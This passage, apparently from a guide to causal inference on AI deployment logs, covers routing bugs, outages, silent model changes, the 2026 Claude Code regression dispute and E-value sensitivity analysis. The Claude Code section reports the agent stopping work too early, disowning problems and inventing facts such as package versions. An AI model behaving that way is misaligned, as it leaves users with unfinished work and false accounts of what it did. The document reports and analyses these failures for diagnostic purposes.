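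Comparing requests just below and just above the 200,000-token limit assumes that everything else affecting failure changes smoothly there. That assumption is wrong if users or software adjust requests to stay below the limit. For example, a coding agent may summarise a long session whenever it approaches the limit. Suppose each 1,000-token band normally contains 1,000 requests, but the last band below the limit also contains 800 summarised sessions. If the summarised sessions fail 25% of the time and the other requests fail 10% of the time, the band's failure rate is 16.7%. The long-context server, with a failure rate of 13%, would then look safer than the ordinary one.

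Counting requests in each length band would reveal any pile-up near the 200,000-token limit. The analyst can also check whether domain, user type or estimated difficulty jumps at the limit, and look for jumps at other lengths where no rule applies. Even a sound estimate covers only requests near the limit. It doesn't show how the long-context server would handle a short request, or how length itself affects failure.

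If the software truncates inputs at a length limit, an input that is one token too long loses only one token. The failure rate should then start to rise faster at the limit, without a jump, so the analyst should compare the slopes of the lines fitted below and above the limit. A jump is more likely if the software drops a whole message or document as soon as the input is too long.

### Misrouted requests in 2025

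When a system sends long inputs to one kind of server and short ones to another, the log has no short requests on the long-context servers. An analyst can't separate the effect of the server from that of length, except near the length cutoff. A bug at Anthropic briefly sent some short requests to long-context servers.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug that, from August 5, sent some short Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming one-million-token context window. The bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change to load balancing on August 29 increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4 and finished rolling it out across platforms by September 18.

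Comparing misrouted short requests with correctly routed ones could identify how the long-context configuration affects failure on short inputs. A regression discontinuity estimates the configuration's effect at the length limit, so using both methods would show whether the configuration does more harm to short inputs or long ones. The comparison couldn't identify the effect of length, because both groups of requests were short.

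The comparison would be fair only if misrouting was unrelated to the task. The postmortem doesn't explain which requests the bug misrouted. Someone with the logs could compare the prompts, users and regions of misrouted and correctly routed requests from the same hour. Comparing within the hour matters because the share of misrouted traffic varied so much. If tasks were easier than usual in the hour with the highest share, pooling all hours would make misrouting look less harmful than it was.

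Repeated routing to the same server is a more serious problem. Anthropic describes its routing as "sticky", so once a request went to the wrong server, its follow-ups were likely to go there too. Requests from the same conversation are therefore not independent. If each conversation contained 20 requests that all succeeded or failed together, 10,000 requests would provide only as much information as 500 independent ones.

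Sticky routing also brings back reverse causation. A bad answer prompts follow-ups, which go to the same server with the bad answer still in the conversation, so an analyst who counts requests may count the effects of one bad answer many times. The analyst can avoid this by using one row per conversation and classifying each conversation by the server that handled its first request. This estimates the effect of starting on the wrong server, including its effects on the rest of the conversation.

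Comparing affected users with unaffected ones would also be misleading, because heavy users had more chances to be affected. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. If every message had an independent 0.8% chance of this, the bug would affect about 8% of people who sent 10 messages and 55% of those who sent 100. Affected and unaffected users would therefore differ even if the bug did no harm.

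The overlap with other bugs weakens any comparison over time. A configuration error corrupted some Sonnet 4 responses from August 25 to September 2, for instance by inserting Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A bug in how the system selected likely words may also have affected Sonnet 4. *Model output quality* (2025), a page on Anthropic's status site, lists a second bug on that model from August 26 to September 5, but engineers later failed to reproduce the word-selection bug on Sonnet 4.

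Suppose misrouting added 10 points to a request's failure rate, and the other bugs added 0.5 points to the rate for all Sonnet 4 requests. Between early August and the worst hour, the misrouted share rose by 15.2 points, which would add about 1.5 points to the overall failure rate. An analyst who used the date as an instrument would divide the total rise of about 2.0 points by 0.152 and conclude that misrouting added 13.3 points. Starting the comparison on August 27, when the other bugs were already present, would help only if their effects stayed steady after that.

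The cloud platforms that resell Claude offer a partial check. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and affected fewer than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Vertex AI customers could therefore serve as the comparison group in a difference-in-differences analysis. However, the other two bugs affected neither platform, so the estimate would combine the effects of all three.

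The postmortem reports how many requests went to the wrong servers, but not how much more often those requests failed, so outsiders can't estimate the effect. Anthropic could if it kept a record of which server handled each request. The most credible analysis would compare the first requests of conversations from the same hour.

### Outages and a 19-day suspension

An outage can push users to another model whether or not their tasks suit it. The analyst compares the failure rate during the outage with the rate at similar times without one, then divides the difference by the share of requests that moved. This is another instrumental-variable estimate, and it requires that the outage affected failures only by changing the model and that the same kinds of tasks kept arriving. Both assumptions are doubtful if the outage interrupts sessions or leads people with less urgent work to stop.

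Short outages may also move too few requests between models for an effect to be detectable. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) records an incident on June 16 in which all Opus and Sonnet models had errors for 37 minutes, and Opus 4.8 then had an average error rate of 10% for the next 80 minutes. The second phase is more useful because users could switch to a model that worked. But suppose 5,000 requests for Opus 4.8 arrived in that phase and users sent half of those that returned errors to another model. Only 5% of the requests would have moved. If the other model failed 4 percentage points more often, the overall failure rate would rise by 0.2 points, less than the standard error of about 0.3 points for a 5% failure rate.

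A much longer interruption began on June 12, 2026, when a US government export control directive led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model three days after release. Access returned on July 1. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 on public GitHub projects and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The Fable 5 users did most of their work during the suspension with Opus 4.8. The outcome was whether a pull request was merged (accepted into the project) within seven days.

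Hua's difference-in-differences model is

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + β₀P0ᵢₜ + β₁P1ᵢₜ + β₃P3ᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here αᵢ is developer i's usual merge rate and γₜ is the change shared by all developers on day t. P0, P1 and P3 mark the Fable 5 users' pull requests before the model's release, during its first days and after its return. The suspension period is the baseline, so the effect of access is the average of β₁ and β₃. The day terms remove the effects of events that affected both groups equally, which would include the Opus 4.8 errors on June 16.

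Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 points (interval −1.4 to +4.3). The share of developers' pull requests that named Fable 5 was 82.3% before the suspension, 0.9% during it and 26.9% afterwards, so access raised the share by about 54 points on average. Dividing 1.4 by 0.54 gives an effect of about 2.7 points for pull requests that used Fable 5 (−2.6 to +8.0). This assumes that access affected the merge rate only through those pull requests. Hua notes that speed and usage limits may also have changed when developers switched models.

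Hua tested for parallel trends by comparing the weeks before the release with the suspension, since nobody had Fable 5 in either period. If the trends were parallel, the estimate should be close to zero. It was −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1, which is compatible with parallel trends but also with a divergence larger than the estimated effect.

The comparison failed more clearly for a second outcome, pull requests per day. Among Fable 5 users, these rose slightly, from 4.8 before the release to 5.2 after access returned. In the comparison group they fell from 6.5 to 3.4, which Hua links to how the study sampled those developers. A difference-in-differences estimate would have included that fall in the estimated effect of Fable 5, so Hua did not rely on one.

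Hua concludes that Fable 5's better benchmark scores did not translate into more finished work, but the suspension alone doesn't establish that. Before the release, about 93% of the Fable 5 users' pull requests were already being merged. The interval includes a gain of 4.3 points, which would eliminate more than half of the unmerged pull requests. In a sample, 95% of the pull requests had been merged by their own authors, so a merge shows that the author was satisfied, not that the code was good. Hua also examined five ordinary model upgrades and found no gain in merge rates, with a narrower interval, but developers chose whether to switch.

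An unadjusted comparison of the two models favoured Opus 4.8 instead. On seven Wednesdays in July and August, pull requests that named Opus 4.8 had a merge rate 2.6 percentage points higher than those that named Fable 5. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same repository, the gap shrank to 0.9 points and was not statistically significant.

What researchers can measure from an interruption also depends on what users switch to. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied a national ban on ChatGPT and checked whether developers had turned to other AI tools. For one check, they compared projects in programming languages that GitHub Copilot supported with projects in languages it didn't. If many developers had switched to Copilot, the ban's effect should have differed between the two groups.

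### Comparing users of one version

*Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026) proposes an estimator for launches that reach all users at once. It measures whether a better model makes people use a product more, not whether it reduces failures. The method relies on a model's quality varying between types of task, so that people who mostly write code and people who mostly write fiction experience different quality from the same version.

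Each user's exposure to quality is a weighted average:

Q = Σ (share of the user's past work in a category × the version's quality score in that category)

In Tribbia's synthetic data, the latest version scores 4.41 for coding and 3.77 for creative writing. A user whose past work was 80% coding and 20% writing has an exposure of 4.28, and a user with the opposite mix has 3.90. The estimator subtracts the average for all users of that version, which removes effects they share, such as those of publicity or season. It then tests whether users with higher exposure are active on more days.

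The shares come from an earlier period and stay fixed. If the analyst updated them, users who responded to the new version by shifting towards tasks the model had become good at would appear to have higher exposure. Fixed shares avoid this, but they are a noisy measure of what people do later, which pulls the estimate towards zero.

Tribbia tested the method only on synthetic data, with 100,000 simulated users, 26 weeks and a known effect. The method recovered 81% to 88% of the effect on active days, compared with 62% when the task shares were updated. Dividing one estimate, 0.876, by the average correlation between earlier and later task shares, 0.861, gave 1.017, compared with a true value of 1. The same correction made the estimates worse for session length and the risk of leaving. For session length, it changed the estimate from 0.396 to 0.459, when the true value was 0.400.

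The simulation can't test the main assumption, that coders and writers with the same subscriptions and earlier activity would be equally active if they experienced the same quality. Between the first and last versions, coding scores rose by 0.91 and writing scores by 0.98. Coders are exposed to higher quality under both versions, so the comparison depends heavily on lasting differences between the two groups. Tribbia acknowledges that the method fails if the groups' activity follows different trends for other reasons.

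The assumption would be even harder to defend if the outcome were failure, because a user's mix of tasks affects failure directly. The estimator would then attribute part of the effect of task difficulty to the model's quality.

### Changes behind a fixed model name

All these designs require the analyst to know what changed and when. Users of a hosted model may not know, because the provider can change the model without changing its name. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models to decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. The study made 248,400 calls to models from five providers in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

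Only one of the four models tested in the first round was still available to Facchini under the same identifier a year later. That model still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage was about four fifths of its original size, and its overall pattern of bias had changed significantly. The same model name in a log therefore doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. The study measured bias in one kind of decision, so it doesn't show that the model's failure rate changed, and two measurements a year apart can't date the change precisely.

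Version drift, in Facchini's terms, is a change in how the provider delivers a model, such as new infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. Product drift is the replacement or removal of the model itself. The 2025 misrouting was version drift because the affected requests still went to Sonnet 4 but ran on servers with a different configuration.

An undeclared change can bias a comparison over time. In the hypothetical default change, if the provider had also altered the model in the second week and added 0.7 points to everyone's failure rate, half of the estimated 2 points would be due to the altered model rather than to effort. Kireyev reduced this risk by using dated model versions, so that at least 99.7% of the conversations in each WildChat group came from a single version. This prevents an analyst from mixing releases, but the provider could still change how it runs a given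 release.

Comparing groups at the same time protects better against hidden changes, because a change that affects both groups equally cancels out. An operator can also send the model a fixed set of prompts every day and look for sudden shifts in the results, but the prompts have to be sensitive enough to reveal small faults. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems in 2025, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes.

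## The 2026 dispute over Claude Code session logs

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that the coding agent had become worse. The most detailed complaint used a customer's session logs and linked the decline to one change in the product. Anthropic later attributed the decline to three other changes. The figures published from the logs are detailed enough to test much of the complaint's argument.

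### Who wrote the report

According to VentureBeat, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, filed the complaint as a public GitHub issue on April 2, 2026. In the introduction, Laurenzo describes mining months of logs. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* notes that Claude generated the report that follows.

Another engineer, benvanik (2026), published the report as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, with a note that Claude had produced it from benvanik's data. In *Issue*, a Hacker News discussion of the complaint, a user called noxa claimed to be the author and linked to a script on benvanik's page. Laurenzo most likely filed a report that Claude had written from benvanik's logs.

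The tables therefore seem to describe how one person worked. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, Laurenzo wrote that every senior engineer on the team had similar experiences, but the report has no separate figures for them.

### What changed in the sessions

The report covers 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls between January 30 and April 1. Claude's behaviour changed a great deal in that time:

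| Measure | Jan 30–Feb 12 | Feb 13–Mar 7 | Mar 8–23 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files that Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Anthropic began hiding the model's reasoning text during the same period. The hidden share of reasoning blocks rose from 1.5% on March 5 to 58.4% on March 8 and 100% by March 12. The report's summary claims that this rollout "correlates precisely" with the decline. Later parts argue instead that the model had begun to reason less and that hiding the text kept users from noticing.

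No measure in the table records whether the code worked. Reads per edit can also fall when the work is going badly, because an agent that keeps retrying a broken change makes more edits without reading more files.

### A decline that began before the hiding

The hiding began on March 5, so it can't have caused a drop in files read per edit that was mostly over by February 22. Claude read 6.3 files per edit in the week of February 2, 2.8 in the week of February 16 and 2.2 in the week of March 9, when the hiding became almost complete.

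The estimated length of the reasoning follows the same pattern. The median was about 2,200 characters until February 8 and fell 67%, to 720, by late February. It was 560 in the first five days of March and 600 after March 12, so the reasoning did not get shorter once all of it was hidden.

The estimate relies on the length of each reasoning block's signature, an encrypted string that remains when the readable text is hidden. Across 7,146 blocks that had both a signature and readable text, their lengths had a correlation of 0.971. The readable text is only a summary of the reasoning (patrick, 2026, *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*), and the signature contains the reasoning in encrypted form. Signature length may therefore be a reasonable guide to how much the model reasoned. But benvanik's logs can't be used to check whether the relationship stayed the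 same after March 12, because they contain no readable reasoning from then on.

Reasoning and file reading both fell in February, which is better evidence that less reasoning led to worse work. But another change in mid-February could explain both declines, such as a shift to simpler tasks, which may need less reasoning and less reading.

The baseline also rests on few edits. The report counts 72 edits without a recent read in the first two weeks and gives their share as 6.2%, which implies about 1,160 edits in total. The same calculation gives about 14,400 for the next 23 days. The number of reads per edit was already unstable before February 9, the date of the earliest product change that Anthropic has mentioned. It fell from 21.8 in the last days of January to 6.3 the following week.

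The gradual rollout offered a better way to test the effect of hiding the reasoning. On March 7, about a quarter of the reasoning blocks were hidden. An analyst could compare sessions with hidden reasoning to sessions with visible reasoning from the same day and project, which would largely remove the influence of workload and other product changes. The comparison would be fair only if the rollout selected sessions for reasons unrelated to their tasks. If only newly opened sessions had hidden reasoning, for instance, the two groups would also differ in age. The report doesn't include this comparison.

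### More agents and more projects

The workload changed along with the product. In February, benvanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of IREE, a compiler project. By early March, he was running five to ten or more, spread over 10 projects. Agents started by other agents made 26% of the requests in March.

This expansion could change the measures even if the model stayed the same. A person supervising ten sessions can give less guidance to each, and new projects contain less code to read.

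Some Reddit users complained that Claude Code passes tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. If so, users who relied more on helper agents would also have more of their work done by a weaker model.

Earlier output can also make later tasks harder. In February, benvanik merged 191,000 lines of code. One commenter in *Issue* suggested that so many agents had written so much code that Claude could no longer maintain the codebase, and criticised the report for overlooking this confounder.

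A change in the mix of work would have to be large to explain the whole decline. Suppose an agent reads eight files per edit in existing code and one in new code. The average would fall from 6.6 to 2.0 only if new code's share of edits rose from 20% to 86%. According to the report, the expansion came in early March, after most of the fall in file reads, so it probably explains part of the later decline better than it explains February's.

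The request counts can't settle the matter because February's records must be incomplete. They show 1,498 requests, but the user wrote 5,608 prompts that month, and each prompt needs at least one request. The 80-fold rise in requests that the report gives for February to March is therefore unreliable, as is its estimate that the degraded model used 15 to 20 times as much computing per useful result.

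### A detector built after failures began

One figure in the report comes from a script that runs when Claude is about to stop working. The script searches Claude's last message for phrases such as "known limitation" or "should I continue". If it finds one, it blocks the stop and tells Claude to carry on. The script fired 173 times after March 8, and the report gives a count of zero before that.

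That zero means little unless someone also searched the older logs. The published script checks only the current message, and the report describes no search of earlier sessions. The script's phrases came from specific incidents in which Claude had tried to stop too soon. Nobody had built the script yet in February, so it could not have detected this behavior then, however often it occurred.

Suppose the invented log's 10,000 requests arrive evenly over two months, with 344 failures in each month. If the operator installs a detector at the start of the second month and it catches half of the failures, the count of detected failures rises from 0 to 172 even though the failure rate stays the same.

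The report's own data give a reason to doubt the zero. Users corrected Claude for disowning a problem in 6 prompts before March 8 and in 13 afterwards, so the behaviour existed earlier, though it may have been rarer.

Running the script on older logs would help, but phrases taken from March's failures would still match March's wording best. A fairer method would have reviewers label a random sample of messages from every period without seeing the dates. One commenter in *Issue* searched 80 sessions for the script's phrases but did not share the results.

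The count also has smaller problems. The detection categories add up to 149 and the daily figures to 176, but the stated total is 173.

Self-corrections and interruptions are better evidence, because the report measures them per tool call in every period. But a user who is watching closely will interrupt more often, and after March 8 benvanik stopped running many sessions at once and went back to supervising one at a time.

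### Anthropic's first reply

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny that hiding the reasoning affected only the display and did not change how much the model reasoned. The change reduced delays because Anthropic no longer had to produce summaries of the reasoning. The steady signature lengths around the rollout fit this explanation.

Cherny also suggested that Claude might have mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning when it analysed the transcripts. This criticism is only partly fair, since the report used signatures to estimate the length of the hidden text.

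Cherny pointed to two other changes to explain the earlier fall in reasoning. Adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason, became the default on February 9, and the default effort for Opus 4.6 dropped to medium on March 3. The lower effort setting came too late to explain the decline in February, but adaptive thinking fits the timing well. But it arrived with the launch of Opus 4.6, so the sessions before and after the change may also have used different models.

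The users' settings complicate this explanation. According to *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), Laurenzo answered that the team had already been using maximum effort. On Hacker News, noxa wrote that the problem had lasted a month even with maximum effort on and adaptive thinking disabled. If those settings applied throughout March and worked as intended, neither of Cherny's changes can explain that month's results. Adaptive thinking could still have caused the fall in February, because noxa did not say when the settings were changed.

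In a later comment, bcherny described five transcripts from a different user. Anthropic's records confirmed that every request used high effort. Yet the turns in which Claude invented facts, such as a software version or a list of packages, contained no reasoning, while turns with deep reasoning were correct.

If the model skips reasoning mainly on tasks that look easy, those turns should have failed less often, so task difficulty doesn't readily explain the pattern. But the user chose these transcripts because something went wrong in them, so they can't show how often turns without reasoning succeed. A stronger test would rerun the same turns with a fixed amount of reasoning.

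### Three changes at different times

Anthropic published a fuller account on April 23. It traced the complaints to three changes, each of which affected different sessions:

| Change | In force | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Those that used the default |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Those that had been idle for over an hour |
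| Instruction to write shorter messages | April 16 to April 20 | Those that received the new system prompt |

InfoQ found that the symptoms in the report aligned closely with these causes, although Anthropic's account did not verify every claim. The dates align less well, because the logs end on April 1 and so contain nothing from the third change and only a week of the second. The first change began after most of the fall in file reads, and it would not have affected sessions that already used maximum effort. Anthropic confirmed that Claude Code became worse for some users, but the changes it described explain little of the decline in these logs.

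Changes that overlap in time confound one another when an analyst compares only dates. Suppose the operator of the invented log lowers the default effort and hides the reasoning text in the same week. Lower effort raises the failure rate by 2 percentage points for the 80% of requests that follow the default, and hiding the text has no effect. The overall failure rate rises from 6.9% to 8.5%, and an analyst can't tell from the dates alone which change was responsible.

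Comparing requests that follow the default with those that don't can separate the effect of changing the default from the effect of the hiding. In this example, failures rise by 2 points among requests that follow the default and stay the same among the rest, even though the hiding applied to both. Anthropic could make a similar difference-in-differences comparison for its effort change. For the bug, it could compare sessions with and without a long pause, before and after March 26.

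Anthropic's evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems, partly because an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic does not identify that change. If it was the hiding of reasoning, which the report blamed for the problems, then it kept one of the real faults from affecting many sessions.

The instruction to write shorter messages had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic then ran a wider set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This is stronger evidence about cause than a comparison of dates, because the test changed the prompt and kept the model and tasks the same. But it was one result among several, Anthropic gave no margin of error, and evaluation results may not match performance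 on users' work.

Outside benchmarks did not settle the dispute either. *The Claude Code Nerf* notes that a daily public benchmark still showed no problem when the report appeared. Since Anthropic's own evaluations had missed real faults, this was weak evidence that nothing was wrong. A widely shared claim that Opus 4.6 now hallucinated 98% more was also weak evidence that the model had declined. Okoth (2026) reports in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'* that the claim compared two different sets of tasks, and that results on the tasks common to both had barely changed.

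### An interested party's account

Anthropic had better data than its customers, but also a commercial interest in the explanation. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the company first implied that users were largely to blame, then presented some changes as benefits to them, and finally acknowledged the three mistakes. Many users suspected that the company was short of computing capacity and had reduced Claude's reasoning to save money.

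Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied any link between its changes and limits on computing capacity. The company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but that the faults had specific technical causes. Both statements can be true. A lower effort setting reduces both delays and computing costs, so researchers can't infer Anthropic's motive from the setting's effect on failures.

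The report's evidence for rationing is weak. After the reasoning was hidden, median signature length varied 8.8-fold between hours of the day, compared with 2.6-fold before. The report presents this as a sign that reasoning depended on server load. But the 8.8-fold figure depends on an hour with only 13 reasoning blocks. Without that hour and another with 50 blocks, the variation falls to 2.6-fold, the same as before.

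### What the outside analyst lacked

The logs were good evidence that Claude was behaving differently in these sessions, and they prompted a useful public examination of the product. Finding the cause also required a reliable record of the model, effort setting and software version used for each request. Cherny could look up the effort setting in Anthropic's records, while outsiders had to rely on what users remembered or had configured.

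The analyst also had no data from other users for comparison. Anthropic could check whether people who kept the same workload saw the same decline in February, because it had many users' sessions, including the roughly 400,000 that Hitzig and colleagues studied. Public complaints are a poor substitute because people who notice no decline have little reason to post.

An outsider could have tested the report's main claim. According to bcherny, users could turn the reasoning summaries back on in their settings. The outsider could have chosen at random whether each new session showed them, then had reviewers judge the code without knowing the setting. This would have tested whether hiding the summaries affected the code, though it could not have recreated the product as it was in January.

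## How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Analysts who rely on logs can rarely rule out a confounder that nobody recorded. In a sensitivity analysis, they calculate how strong such a confounder would have to be to change their conclusion. Early work by Cornfield and colleagues on smoking and lung cancer showed that a single yes-or-no trait could explain the whole link only if the ratio of its frequency in smokers to its frequency in nonsmokers was at least as large as the same ratio for lung cancer. In the invented log, long inputs fail 5.1 times as often as short ones, so a hidden trait that explained the whole difference would have to be at least 5.1 times as common among long inputs as among short ones.

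### A limit on the confounding

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derive a stricter condition, which also covers confounders with many levels and several confounders at once:

true ratio ≥ observed ratio / B, where B = (R_C × R_F) / (R_C + R_F − 1)

- **R_C** is the confounder's link to the condition. It is the largest ratio by which any level of the confounder is more common with the condition than without it.
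- **R_F** is the confounder's link to failure. It is the largest ratio between the failure rates at two levels of the confounder, among requests that all have the condition or all lack it.
- **B** is the most by which a confounder with these two links can inflate the observed ratio.

Suppose the invented log didn't record difficulty, but an analyst knew how strongly difficulty was linked to input length and to failure. Hard tasks are 6 times as common among long inputs as among short ones (60% against 10%), and they fail 10 times as often as easy tasks at either length. B is therefore (6 × 10)/(6 + 10 − 1), or 4. Dividing the crude ratio of 5.1 by 4 shows that long inputs must multiply the failure rate by at least about 1.3, which is consistent with the true factor of 1.5.

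If the strength of one link is known, the formula also gives how strong the other would have to be. If hard tasks are 6 times as common among long inputs as among short ones, they would have to fail about 27 times as often as easy tasks to explain the whole crude ratio.

### The E-value

An analyst who can't estimate either link can report a single number instead. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, define the E-value as the smallest strength that both links would need, if they were equally strong, to explain away an association. Setting R_C and R_F equal and B equal to the observed ratio RR gives

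E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a ratio below 1, the analyst first takes its inverse. The crude ratio in the invented log has an E-value of about 9.6. A hidden confounder could explain the whole association if it were 9.6 times as common among long inputs as among other inputs and made failure 9.6 times as likely. If either of these associations is weaker than that, the other must be stronger. VanderWeele and Ding also recommend an E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to 1. Here that end is about 4.4, which has an E-value of 8.2.

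The bounding formula rules out difficulty as the whole explanation, because difficulty's two links together give a B of 4, which is less than the crude ratio of 5.1. The E-value of 9.6 doesn't rule it out by itself, because one of those links, the 10-fold difference in failures, is stronger than 9.6. Difficulty still accounts for most of the crude ratio, and two links of about 6.2 each would be enough to reduce it to the true 1.5. An operator deciding whether to build a trimming tool needs to know how large the effect is, and a high E-value suggests at most that it is not zero.

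### Why the number needs a named confounder

*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) gives no cut-off for a large E-value, because what counts as large depends on which confounders are plausible and which the analyst has already adjusted for. VanderWeele and Mathur ask researchers to name the confounders they suspect and to compare the E-value with how strongly the measured variables are associated with the exposure and the outcome.

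*Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) reviewed 87 papers with 516 E-values. Only 19 of the papers related their E-values to the expected strength of confounders in their field. The median E-value was nearly the same whether researchers thought confounding probably affected their results (1.88) or probably didn't (1.82).

Data on coding agents show how strong an ordinary confounder can be. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from five agents. Maintainers merged 53.8% of those that listed a co-author and 79.8% of the others. Pull requests with a listed co-author were therefore 2.3 times as likely to go unmerged (46.2% against 20.2%), which gives an E-value of 4.0. But when pull requests were compared within each agent, the association reversed for four of the five. An analyst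 whose log did not record the agent might have found an E-value of 4.0 reassuring. The E-value also depends on the choice of outcome, and for the same data it is only 2.3 when the outcome is a merge.

MacLehose, Ahern and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Making Assumptions in Bias Analysis*, object that the E-value assumes an extreme case, in which every request with the condition also has the confounder. They recommend stating how common the confounder is. If p₁ is the share of hard tasks among long inputs and p₀ the share among short ones, the crude ratio is too high by a factor of

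(1 + p₁(R_F − 1)) / (1 + p₀(R_F − 1))

In every row below, hard tasks are 6 times as common among long inputs and fail 10 times as often, so B is always 4.

| Hard tasks among long inputs | Hard tasks among short inputs | Inflation of the ratio | Crude 5.1 after correction |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 16.7% | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 60% | 10% | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 5% | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 6% | 1% | 1.4 | 3.6 |

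The second row is for the invented log. MacLehose and colleagues argue that E-values are unnecessary, and possibly misleading, when the main worry is a known but unmeasured confounder. Task difficulty is that kind of confounder. An operator could have reviewers rate a random sample of requests, estimate the two shares and the difference in failure rates, and correct the ratio directly, though the result would be only as accurate as the ratings.

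The E-value also covers only confounding, so a high value doesn't rule out uneven failure labels or reverse causation. When users wrote follow-ups mostly because a response had failed, requests with a follow-up failed 7.5 times as often as the others. That ratio has an E-value above 14, although the follow-ups caused none of the failures.

### Sensitivity analysis on AI data

Kireyev used a related measure, Rosenbaum's Γ (gamma), in the study of refusals in real chat logs. Even two closely matched prompts may differ in some hidden way that makes the model more likely to refuse one of them. Kireyev suggests that the embeddings might miss wording meant to get around the model's safeguards, or a feature of the prompt's style. Γ is the factor by which such a difference would have to multiply the odds of a refusal to overturn the estimate, assuming the worst about how it affects the user's next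 step.

Kireyev treats a Γ of 3 or more as strong. That threshold may be reasonable for refusals of near-identical prompts, because many of them depend on chance in the model's word choice. It would be too low for input length in the invented log, where the odds of a long input are 13.5 times as high for hard tasks as for easy ones.

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, 2025) measured how superficial cues affect language models' answers, and the E-value formula applies directly to their risk ratios. They asked ten models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and selected a set in which several cues varied independently. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was almost twice as likely to answer correctly when the larger item was in the position the model preferred. A ratio of 2 has an E-value of about 3.4. For two other cues, an item's popularity and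 its association with words such as "longest", the ratios were typically between 1.05 and 1.25, which gives E-values of about 1.3 to 1.8.

The E-value for the effect of order is higher but less useful, because Lehmann and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders, so no hidden trait of the rivers could explain that effect. They couldn't change how popular a river is, so a fairly weak hidden trait could explain the result for popularity.

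### Comparison with a measured confounder

It can be easier to judge whether a hidden confounder is stronger than a recorded one than to guess its strength outright. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, developed a method for linear regression that allows this comparison. Its basic formula is

bias = √(R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D)) × s_Y / s_D

The hidden confounder explains a share R²_D of the variation in the condition that remains after accounting for the measured columns. It explains a share R²_Y of the variation in failure that remains after accounting for the measured columns and the condition. The standard deviations of this remaining variation are s_D for the condition and s_Y for failure.

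In the invented log, difficulty explains 25% of the variation in length and 9.3% of the variation in failure that length does not explain. With s_Y = 0.2455 and s_D = 0.4, the bias is 10.8 percentage points. Subtracting it from the crude difference of 15.4 points leaves 4.6 points, the same estimate as in the earlier linear regression on length and difficulty. The method's counterpart to the E-value is the robustness value. Here it is 22%, so a confounder that explained 22% of the unexplained variation in both length and failure could reduce the estimate to zero.

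Now suppose the log records whether each task involves coding, and that 60% of hard tasks and 20% of easy ones do, whatever their length. Controlling for coding lowers the estimate from 15.4 to 14.3 points. The analyst can then calculate how much further a hidden confounder could lower it, depending on how much of the variation in both length and failure the confounder explains.

| Hidden confounder compared with coding | Lowest possible estimate |
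|---|---:|
| Equally strong | 13.2 points |
| 5 times as strong | 8.2 points |
| 10 times as strong | 0.5 points |

The part of difficulty that coding doesn't capture explains about 7 times as much of the variation in length as coding does, and 8.5 times as much of the variation in failure. Using those figures brings the estimated effect of long inputs back to 4.6 points. An analyst who assumed that nothing hidden could matter more than coding would instead conclude that the effect is at least 13 points. Comparing a hidden cause with a logged variable is only useful if the logged variable is plausibly as important. The results of rerunning the same tasks would be a better benchmark than domain, language or subscription tier.

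Analysts also need to use the full method. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett warn in *sensemakr*, a tutorial on software for these calculations, that inserting a measured variable's R² values directly into the bias formula can seriously underestimate the bias from an equally strong confounder. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) adds that earlier methods can give wrong answers about robustness when the measured variables are correlated with the missing one. Such correlation is nearly always present in a deployment log, since domain and difficulty are related.

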